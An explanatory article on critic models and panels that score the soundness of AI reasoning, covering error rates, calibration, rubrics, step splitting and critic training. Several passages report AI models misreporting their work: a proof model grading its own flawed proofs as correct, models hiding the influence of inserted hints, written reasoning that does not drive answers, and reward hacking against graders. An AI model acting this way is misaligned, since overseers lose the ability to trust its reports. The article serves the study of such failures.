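# Scoring the Soundness of AI Reasoning with Critic Models and Panels of Evaluators

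## Critic models and why reasoning is scored apart from answers

A critic model is a language model that reads a problem together with another model's reasoning and returns a score, usually with the faults it found. Developers use critics to compare models, to choose the best of several attempts at a problem, and to supply the reward when they train a model by trial and error. When the answer is a number or code that can be tested, an ordinary program can do much of this work with less computation. But developers need a critic to judge whether an argument written in prose holds up and whether the confidence expressed in it is justified, because an ordinary program can't check either.

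A school problem illustrates the difference. A triangular sign has a base of 4 metres and a height of 6 metres. Both faces need paint, and one litre covers 8 square metres. How many litres does the job take? Suppose a model writes:

1. The area of a triangle is its base times its height, so the sign has an area of 4 × 6 = 24 square metres.
2. The painter therefore has 24 square metres to cover.
3. At 8 square metres per litre, the job takes 24 ÷ 8 = 3 litres.

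Three litres is correct, but only because two errors cancel. Step 1 leaves out the factor of one half in the formula for a triangle's area, which doubles the size of each face, and step 2 omits the second face, which halves the total. An answer checker, a program that compares the final answer with a stored one, passes the solution because both are 3. If the customer wanted only one face painted, the same mistake in step 1 would give 3 litres when the right answer is 1.5.

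Reasoning is sound when its premises are true and every step follows from what came before. The solution fails this standard at step 1, regardless of its final answer.

Real models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution to a problem about face masks in which the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues sorted such cases from a small model whose training had rewarded only right answers. One category is numerical coincidence, like simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes. In another, the solution wanders and then jumps to the correct result without deriving it. When the model had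 to answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely replies 83 percent of the time for problems where it had jumped, against 63 percent for the other categories. Mang and colleagues think this suggests that the model had partly memorised the answers, though they note that the evidence is only a correlation.

How often a solution with the right answer contains a wrong step depends on the model and on what counts as an error. *ProcessBench* (2024) reported wrong steps in 32.2 percent of right-answer solutions by 2024 models on one set of olympiad-level problems and 51.8 percent on another. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate in 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24, or about 16 percent, contained a false step. In 22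 of those, the error did not undermine the conclusion because the model had repaired it or made it while exploring, it concerned a side remark, or it was a slip that the final result did not depend on. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument.

The subjects and marking rules differ, so these figures do not measure a trend. Still, two cases in 154 suggest that checking only the answers misses little of importance when strong models take exam-style questions. The argument for critics is stronger for work that has no answer to check, such as a proof or a piece of research. It is also stronger for training, where rewarding a model only for right answers does not favor sound reasoning over flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer.

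### Evaluators and the labels they are tested against

An evaluator is any judge of reasoning, whether a critic model, a program or a person. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides automatic evaluators into symbolic verifiers (answer checkers, compilers, unit tests, proof checkers), learned verifiers, and hybrids that run the tests first and then use a learned judge for the rest. Usage of "critic model" varies. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) applies it to general language models prompted to judge a reasoning trace, the text between the question and the answer. More broadly, the term also covers models trained to judge reasoning, including process reward models, which score each step of a solution. As an example of a critic's task, a prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) requires the model to mark a solution as flawed if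 any step is invalid or unsupported, even when the final answer is correct, and to name the earliest such step.

A task is verifiable when a program, a proof checker or a known answer can settle whether its result is right. The term usually covers only the result, not the reasoning. The paint problem is verifiable, but the answer checker doesn't assess its three steps. With grade-school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues could grade every final answer by matching strings, but had to pay people to mark the steps.

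To test an evaluator, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which they treat as correct. These labels contain mistakes even for answers. Of 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. Labels for reasoning are less reliable. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models separately debated all 237, and the lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6 percent of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 79.3 percent. When both identified a first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4 percent of the time.

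Other projects also found less agreement on reasoning than on answers. In *IMProofBench* (2025), expert graders of research-level proofs agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether the final result was correct and 66.7 percent of the time on whether the logic was sound. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a critic for question answering with search, reports agreement on its labels as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that state an answer and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, although reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. When a critic matches 80 percent of labels like these, some of the mismatches will be the labellers' mistakes, and some of the matches will be mistakes that the critic and labellers share.

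### Two error rates, and the difference between bias and scatter

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of sound reasoning that an evaluator accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed reasoning that it rejects. Anyone choosing an evaluator needs both, because overall accuracy can be high even when one of them is very low.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge machine-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91 percent of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything (about 92.5 percent).

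The opposite failure also occurs. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the physics solutions without showing them the correct answers. They treat an error as the positive case, so their sensitivity is the TNR as defined above, and their specificity is the TPR. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows three of the eight models, with two simple rules for comparison.

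| Evaluator | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every solution | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.078 | 0.972 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.822 | 0.769 | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.961 | 0.726 | 0.844 |
| Compare the final answer with the key and read nothing else | 1.000 | 0.776 | 0.888 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash catches nearly every flawed solution because it flags nearly every solution. Someone who looked only at the flaws caught would rank it first.

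Evaluators' repeated judgments can also contain two kinds of error. Random scatter is variation with no direction, as when a critic gives the same proof a 6, then an 8, then a 7. Bias is systematic error in one direction. Suppose each score misses the true value by a fixed amount *b* plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging *n* independent scores reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σ/√*n* but leaves the bias *b* unchanged.

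*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three language models to score the diagnoses and clinical reasoning of ten others on 300 patient records. The jurors agreed so closely that taking the median of their scores offered no clear advantage over the mean. But they were consistently stricter than the panels of human experts, which a reader could not have detected from the jurors' scores alone.

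Evaluators can be biased in different directions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three favoured the longer answer, a Claude model slightly favoured the shorter, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Averaging across evaluators can offset opposite biases but not shared ones.

### Two meanings of calibration

A critic is calibrated if its scores match how often the reasoning it scores is sound. If it gives 0.8 to a hundred solutions, about eighty of them should be sound. Mang and colleagues checked a critic that scores solutions from 0 to 10 and found that 98.2 percent of the solutions it scored 0 were flawed, as were 17.6 percent of those it scored 10. The scores therefore separate good from bad reasoning, but a 10 does not guarantee that a solution is sound.

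A reasoning model is well calibrated when the confidence it states in its answers matches how often they are right. A model that claims 90 percent confidence on a hundred questions and gets sixty right is overconfident, even if the critic that later checks its work is accurate. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme form of this overconfidence in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. When they asked their proof-writing model to write and grade a proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model for grading itself accurately, using the separate critic's score as the standard.

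A reasoner that learns to match its confidence to a critic's scores will inherit any miscalibration in those scores.

### From step labels to working critics

The early results come from models that are now several generations old. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. A critic trained on those labels picked correct solutions out of many candidates more reliably than one trained only on final answers. Later methods, which *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews, replaced much of the human labelling with automatic estimates.

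Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, prompted a strong general model to judge without special training. GPT-4's preferences between chatbot replies matched people's more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. On mathematics, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, pooled the verdicts of three smaller models from different developers. On question answering, the gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less than it did for any single judge, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. They left mathematics and reasoning to later work.

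In 2025 and 2026, critics of reasoning came into practical use in evaluation and training. The automatic proof grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave 14 public models average grades that correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems the correlation was 0.87. These correlations compare averages, and a grader can rank models well while misjudging particular proofs, so the paper recommends using the grader alongside human checking. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) relied on automatic grading for most of its reported results. It kept human experts as the standard and treated a gap between automatic and expert grades as a possible sign of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

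Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs, using a critic's score as the reward. In the last two rounds of improving the critic, automatic labelling entirely replaced human experts. The resulting model, with heavy computation at test time, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach beyond mathematics to long-form answers that no program can check. A model researches and writes the marking criteria that determine the reward.

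### Whether calibration carries over and whether agreement removes bias

Most evidence about the reliability of critics comes from tasks with known answers, because reference labels for them are easy to obtain, but critics are needed largely for tasks without known answers. Whether a critic calibrated on checkable tasks can be trusted on uncheckable ones depends on how it reaches its verdicts. In the last row of the table above, comparing final answers with the key beats all eight models on balanced accuracy, yet it catches none of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step. A critic that solves each problem itself and compares conclusions could score very well on that kind of test and still be of little use on an argument whose conclusion it cannot work out.

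The other uncertainty concerns panels, in which several evaluators judge the same item and a rule combines their verdicts. A cautious designer may require unanimity, as *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) does for database code, accepting an output only when every judge approves it. If three evaluators each accept 75 percent of flawed arguments and their errors are independent, all three will accept the same flawed argument 42 percent of the time (0.75 cubed). If they all miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 75 percent, and the second and third evaluators add cost without catching any more flaws. Real panels may be close to this second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones.

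## Deciding what to score

Two careful evaluators can score the same solution differently because one marks it down for skipping a derivation that the other considers obvious. To get consistent scores, a designer has to write down what counts as a fault, decide how much text each verdict covers, and settle borderline cases before collecting labels.

### Five criteria

Lee and Hockenmaier sorted the field's overlapping terms into four criteria: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. Proofs also need a fifth, completeness. The table applies all five to the paint problem, where the sign has a base of 4 metres, a height of 6 metres and two faces to paint.

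| Criterion | Question for the evaluator | A line that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | Does the step agree with the problem and its sources? | "The sign has a base of 5 metres." |
| Logical validity | Does the step follow from what came before? | "Each face is 12 square metres, so the two faces make 26." |
| Completeness | Does the argument establish everything it needs? | "The job clearly takes 3 litres," with no working |
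| Coherence | Has the text already introduced what the step uses? | "Next, double the 12," when no earlier line mentions 12 |
| Usefulness | Does the step help to reach the answer? | "A triangle has three corners." |

The same false statement can be ungrounded or invalid, depending on the question and the earlier steps. Lee and Hockenmaier use the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965 as an example. The claim is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955. It is invalid if the earlier steps give only his birth in 1879 and his age at death, 76, because those premises imply that he died in 1955.

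Coherence is harder to apply consistently. Deleting a line from a correct solution can make the next line incoherent, even though a reader could still derive it. How much a reader needs spelled out is a matter of opinion. Two research groups annotated the same collection of science explanations and disagreed about whether trivial lines, such as one stating that a part of something is in that thing, were necessary.

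A step may be useful because it belongs to a known correct solution, or because a model that continues from it is likely to reach the right answer. Developers need only the correct answer to estimate the second kind of usefulness, but scoring by it can reward unsound steps. Step 2 of the flawed paint solution has the right total area only because two errors cancel, yet nearly every continuation from it will reach the correct answer of 3 litres.

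The difficulty in scoring completeness is deciding which omissions matter. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error merely because its proof was missing. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Its critic must treat an omission as a fault when filling it would take a new lemma, a missing case or a nontrivial inequality, and must name what remains unproved. A proof that skips a hard lemma could pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The first rule suits a search for false statements, and the second suits proofs, whose purpose is to justify a claim.

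Even a clearly defined criterion can produce scores that aren't useful. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark 18 physics solutions on four criteria. As in the main study, the annotators agreed far more often on whether the answer was right than on the exact step where the first error occurred. They chose the same value for coherence in 92 percent of judgments, so that label barely distinguished between solutions. Three-quarters of their labels for error type fell into just two categories. The researchers dropped coherence and error type from the main study. A pilot of 18 solutions is small, but it takes little work and can reveal a useless criterion before anyone labels thousands of examples.

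### Steps, first errors and whole arguments

An evaluator that scores every step of the flawed paint solution will reject steps 1 and 2. Step 3 has no obvious label because it correctly divides a number that came from a mistake.

Projects that label every step need a rule for steps that follow an error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, counts such a step as correct only if it does not rely on the error, or if it corrects or abandons the error. Otherwise the step gets the same error type as the original mistake, as step 3 would here.

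Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had their critic handle two kinds of fault differently. After a critical error, such as a false calculation or a logical fallacy, the critic skips every step that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. After a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but the argument for it is incomplete, the critic assumes the conclusion is true and continues checking. This gives the model a fuller list of faults to repair. Huang and Yang concede that minor gaps may not be well defined, since some readers see a gap where others see a concise argument.

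Scorers who record only the first faulty step don't have to decide how to label the later ones. Yeadon and colleagues define the first faulty step as the earliest one containing a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's previous reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it doesn't count as an error unless the solution makes a false claim along the way. The researchers chose the first false step over the most damaging one because judging damage would add a second, less reliable decision. The drawback is that a harmless slip in a side remark counts the same as a mistake that ruins the argument.

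Verdicts based on separate checks of every step also become harsher as solutions grow longer. Suppose a critic has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, and rejects a solution if it flags any step. It will reject 18 percent of sound ten-step solutions and 64 percent of sound fifty-step ones.

Scoring an argument as a whole doesn't require dividing it into steps. Shao and colleagues used three grades: 1 for a completely correct and clearly demonstrated solution, 0.5 for a generally correct one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or severe omissions. The highest and lowest grades are simple to apply. But a 0.5 can mean either a small mistake or a missing detail, so it is of little help to someone repairing the proof unless the critic also lists the faults.

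Whole-argument grading also needs a rule for cases where the reasoning is right but the answer is wrong, or the reverse. In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can derive a result correctly and then copy the wrong option from a multiple-choice list. A single pass-or-fail mark would treat that slip the same as a worthless derivation, so they label the reasoning and the answer separately.

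### How cutting the text changes the score

Reasoning models write continuous prose, so whoever scores it has to decide where each step ends. That decision affects the score even if the critic makes no mistakes. If the score is the share of sound steps, a six-line solution with one bad line scores 83 percent when each line is a step, 67 percent when each pair of lines is a step, and 0 percent when the whole solution is one step.

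Most projects split reasoning into steps at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a study of panels that judge reasoning. This is fast and repeatable, but models differ in how they lay out text. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) asked each model to put every step on its own line, but its program looked for blank lines. When a model followed the instruction literally, the program treated its reasoning as one long step. The rule's exclusion rate ranged from 0 to 14 percent across four models, which made part of the comparison between them unfair.

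The size of a step varies too. In *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), the researchers split one mathematics model's work at blank lines, which produced about 16 steps of 77 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). For models with longer reasoning, they merged short neighbouring pieces until at most 50 remained. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that a badly placed cut can make a critic penalise a valid step because half of it is missing.

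Letting a language model choose the boundaries could produce more sensible units. *Reasoning Jury* rejected this option because the boundaries changed from run to run and because the model could alter the text while marking it, which would leave a critic judging something the original model never wrote.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, accept that risk so that a critic can check each part of a proof separately. A model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and an optional second pass compares the rewritten version with the original. The critic then examines each module, assuming that the results it cites are correct. One olympiad proof established that a set could not contain both a number *d* and its negative, but a later lemma used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set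 had the same sign. The critic caught the error because it had the exact earlier statement beside the argument that misused it.

On 200 competition proofs, this method gave a better balance between missed errors and false alarms than grading the original steps one at a time, whether or not the critic could see the rest of the solution. So the advantage comes from more than giving the critic less to read. Each module also includes the assumptions its argument may use, which an ordinary paragraph often leaves out.

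### Splitting a judgment into checkable items

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights, that an evaluator checks one at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each problem in medicine and science. Each item had to make sense without the others and had a label such as "essential", "important" or "optional". In one version of the scoring, a judge marks each item as met or unmet, and the score is the weight of the met items divided by the weight of all items.

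Here is a rubric for the paint problem, using Gunjal and colleagues' weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 for those three labels.

| Item | Weight | Checked by | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the area of one face as 12 square metres | 1.0 | Program | Fails |
| Accounts for both faces | 1.0 | Critic | Fails |
| Gives 3 litres as the answer | 1.0 | Program | Passes |
| Takes every quantity from the problem or an earlier line | 0.7 | Critic | Passes |
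| States the units | 0.3 | Program | Passes |

The flawed solution earns 2.0 of the 4.0 available points, or 0.5, despite failing two essential items, because a weighted average lets minor strengths offset major faults. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this by setting the whole score to zero if any essential item fails, so the paint solution would score 0. Shukla and colleagues propose, without experimental results, a geometric mean, which multiplies the component scores and then takes a root. With three components at 0.9 and one at 0, the ordinary mean is about 0.68 and the geometric mean is 0.

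Yu, Wang and colleagues also offer a rule for dividing items between programs and critics. If the response contains a definite value, such as a number, a time or an option letter, a language model extracts it and a program compares it with the target. The model never sees the target, so it can't copy the value from it. Items that depend on meaning go to a critic, which awards 0, 0.5 or 1. Asking a model whether an explanation is correct and having a program check that it replied "yes" doesn't count as a program check under this rule, because the model still makes the judgment. In their audits on tasks involving images, program checks and hidden targets reduced the number of bad responses that wrongly received credit.

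Which value a program checks also matters. A program that checked for a total area of 24 square metres would pass the flawed paint solution, whose total is right by accident. Checking the area of one face would catch the error.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show how much of a solution's reasoning a program can check when the structure of the problem is known. They trained small language models on artificial arithmetic stories in which the problem generator records which quantities each step should use. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid solutions passed every check of format and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. A critic that checked only the arithmetic would have missed them. Even the full checker ignores which operation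 combines two quantities, so it can pass a solution that multiplies where it should add.

Rubrics themselves contain errors, and *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine kinds. For example, an item may ask whether a summary is "clear" without defining the word, or whether the totals on 30 invoices are correct without supplying them. It may combine accuracy, brevity and style into one score. It may demand academic citations for a haiku, or reward ten advantages and ten disadvantages without checking that any are relevant.

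The weights can be wrong even when every item is reasonable. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, the items with more weight tended to be the ones that a panel of five expert personas, simulated by a language model, considered less essential. This result could reflect the panel's mistakes as well as the rubric writers'. Asking a model to review the rubric is not enough either. Aich and colleagues gave a model both deliberately damaged and undamaged rubrics and asked it to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7 percent of the time and recognised only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics.

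Writing items for each problem takes more work than reusing a general list, but Gunjal and colleagues found that it produced better results. Generic items missed the requirements and common mistakes of particular questions. Problem-specific rubrics also helped judges of every size pick the better of two medical answers, and small judges improved most. Machine-written rubrics worked better when they were based on reference answers. In an experiment on medical conversations, models trained with these rubrics scored 35.9 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for human-written rubrics and 32.0 percent for machine-written rubrics that had no reference.

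A rubric based on one solution can penalise a better solution that uses a different method. The grading instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) put mathematical validity ahead of the marking scheme. If a proof uses another valid method, the critic looks for steps that play the same logical role as those in the scheme, and does not deduct marks for missing steps that the method makes unnecessary.

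### Proof quality beyond correctness

Two correct proofs can differ greatly in how easy they are to read, and mathematicians disagree about which qualities they prefer. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) therefore measure specific properties instead of overall elegance. To measure conciseness, they have a model shorten a proof as far as possible without changing its logic, then divide the original word count by the new one. A 300-word proof that shrinks to 100 words scores 3. They also measure how much calculation a proof needs, how hard its ideas are to follow, how many different methods a model finds, and whether the model can use a method on request.

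They compare models in pairs on the same problem, because a long calculation may be avoidable in one problem and necessary in another. They compare only solutions that pass a check for correctness and completeness, because models that failed to solve a problem often wrote simple, elegant but wrong proofs that would otherwise have won.

Across 382 competition problems, most of these qualities were only weakly related to accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Prompting could change each property of the individual proofs, though often with a moderate loss of correctness. For most of the measures, Petrov and colleagues don't treat either end as better, since a student may need detail that an expert would cut. This is a reason for a critic to report such qualities separately from a soundness score.

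### Confidence as a criterion

A solution may also state how sure the model is of its answer. A single answer can't show whether that figure is well calibrated. A model that claims 90 percent confidence and turns out to be wrong may simply have hit the one case in ten that it allowed for. Over many answers, the Brier score measures the mean squared gap between stated confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

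Here *N* is the number of answers, *p* is the confidence stated for each, and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is a perfect score, and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a model gives five answers:

| Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | Right | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | Right | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | Wrong | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | Wrong | 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.51, so the Brier score is 0.302. The confident mistake in the last row accounts for more than half of it. The model's confidence averaged 78 percent, but it got 60 percent right. A confidence of 60 percent on every answer would have lowered the score to 0.24.

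Exaggerating confidence worsens a model's expected score under this rule. If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model gives it probability *p*, the expected squared gap is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*. But a low score requires more than calibration. A model that gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Five answers are also far too few for a real test.

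The Brier score can't be calculated without outcomes, and many tasks that call for a critic have none. The critic can still check whether the cited evidence supports the stated confidence. Suppose a model gives 95 percent confidence that a bridge will last another thirty years, citing one inspection and an assumed traffic load. A critic can't tell from this one forecast whether 95 percent is right, but it can report that the conclusion depends on an untested assumption and that the reasoning leaves out the possibility of heavier traffic.

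Another check is to have the model attempt the same problem several more times. If it reports 95 percent confidence in an answer but half of its attempts reach a different one, its confidence is too high. Agreement between attempts is weaker evidence than disagreement because, as Shukla and colleagues note, the attempts can all share a misconception.

A rubric item for confidence should require evaluators to check what supports the stated figure, since they may otherwise react to hedged wording regardless of the evidence behind it. Aich and colleagues class a rubric as faulty if it penalizes reasonable caveats that the task did not forbid.

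### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

All of these criteria apply to text. A model may settle on an answer through internal computation and then write an argument that had little influence on it, so a sound argument can still be a poor guide to how the model works.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token in turn, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability it gave to its original answer. If that probability is already at its final level before the reasoning begins, the reasoning made no difference. Their measure of causal importance averages the change in probability over all the cuts. For a second measure, sufficiency, they delete any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning,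 then test whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was close to zero on 18. Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning improved its accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had climbed by more than 50 points. These were small models, and they could solve many of the puzzles without writing out their reasoning, so the result may not hold for large models on problems that need long derivations.

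Other experiments show that reasoning text can affect a model's answers without being a valid argument. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model on solutions in which they had shuffled a tenth of the words and symbols in some sentences. None of the reasoning it produced passed their checker, yet it answered 83.9 percent of moderately harder problems correctly, against 83.3 percent for a model trained on clean solutions. They trained another model on problems paired with solutions to other problems. It still got 82 percent right on problems like those in its training, mostly the short ones, but on harder problems it did no better than always answering zero. The researchers stress that invalid text does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

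*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), however, inserted hints into the reasoning of three larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, and compared thousands of their responses with and without the hints. The inserted text changed what the models produced, but the models did not acknowledge its influence. Written reasoning can therefore affect an answer and still give an incomplete account of what caused it.

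*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, describes what evidence would show that a model reasons through its written steps. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, and giving the model the same amount of extra computation without that step's content should not have the same effect. The answer should also become fixed as the text develops, not beforehand. A critic that reads only the finished text can't test any of this.

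How much this limits a critic depends on what its score is for. A mathematician can use a sound proof regardless of how the model found it. Someone who wants to predict whether the model will reason well on the next problem, or to detect hidden motives for an answer, also needs experiments like these. Training can narrow the gap. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues raised both causal importance and sufficiency by showing the model a small set of good worked solutions first, or by rewarding the two properties directly. Rewarding them directly matched the accuracy of training on answers alone.

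## Training the critic

A developer who has written down the criteria can put them in a prompt for a general language model or train a model on labeled reasoning. Training takes more work, and a badly chosen reward can produce a critic that gives the right score for false reasons.

### Prompted, numerical and generative critics

A prompted critic is a general model that receives the problem, the solution and a set of marking instructions. It needs no training data, and a developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt. How well it works depends heavily on the model. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for five prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ProcessBench, where a critic must name the first wrong step in a mathematics solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions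 and the accuracy on sound ones, so a critic that accepts everything scores 0. The five models' average scores ranged from 5 to 33 out of 100.

A numerical process reward model reads the solution once and returns a score for each step. To build one, developers usually replace a language model's next-word prediction layer with a small layer that outputs a number. They then train the model to score correct steps near 1 and wrong steps near 0. Because it needs only one reading per solution, it is suitable for ranking hundreds of candidates. For the flawed paint solution it might return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. Those scores point to step 1 but don't show that the area formula lacks a factor of one half.

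A generative critic writes an analysis before its verdict. People can check the analysis, a solver can use it to repair the solution, and the developer can average the verdicts from several analyses of the same step. The critic trained in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also writes a short Python program to test each step and reads the program's output before deciding. The table shows some of the paper's ProcessBench scores.

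| Critic | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | 83.7 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Numerical | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Numerical | 78.3 |
| 7B critic trained on GenPRM's data without analyses | Numerical | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-7B, one analysis | Generative | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight analyses | Generative | 80.5 |

The last three rows offer the fairest comparison because they use the same 23,000 training examples. In that comparison, writing an analysis raised the score by 15 points. Most of the benefit came from the prose. With eight analyses per step, a critic trained only on written analyses scored 78.8, and one trained only to write and run programs scored 69.6. But some of the gain may come from imitating QwQ-32B, which wrote the analyses in the training data and scores higher than GenPRM-7B when simply prompted.

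Analyses also use computation that could go to the solver instead. On one set of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that it was better to generate more solutions and take the most common answer when the compute budget was small, and to give the critic more computation when the budget was large.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current general models are much stronger, so a developer with access to one should try prompting it first. Training makes more sense when the critic has to be small and cheap enough to run millions of times, or when the prompted model makes a consistent mistake that labelled examples could correct.

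### Where step labels come from

The best-known expert labels are the 800,000 in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected and released. Expert labels judge the reasoning directly, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and they contain mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that annotators qualified for PRM800K by agreeing with reference labels more than 75 percent of the time, which leaves room for many errors.

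PRM800K has another gap, because its annotators stopped at the first wrong step. Current reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it later, and these labels don't show a critic what a correction looks like. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a critic to estimate two probabilities for each step: that it breaks an argument that was valid so far, and that it repairs one that was not. The probability that the argument is valid then changes with each step:

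new probability = old probability × (1 − break) + (1 − old probability) × repair

Suppose step 1 of the paint solution has a break probability of 0.9. The argument starts out valid, so the probability that it is still valid after this step falls from 1 to 0.1. If the next line is "wait, a triangle's area is half of that", with a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9. Gan and colleagues trained this critic on a fifth of PRM800K and many solutions labeled only for their final answer. It outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6 percent when guiding a search for solutions.

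Repeated completion uses a solver model instead of an expert to label steps. The developer cuts a solution off after a given step, has the solver finish it many times, and records how often it reaches the known answer. This needs no human step labels, but it uses a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues generated up to 2,048 solutions per problem, then 32 to 128 completions for each step. At 64 completions per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 640 completions.

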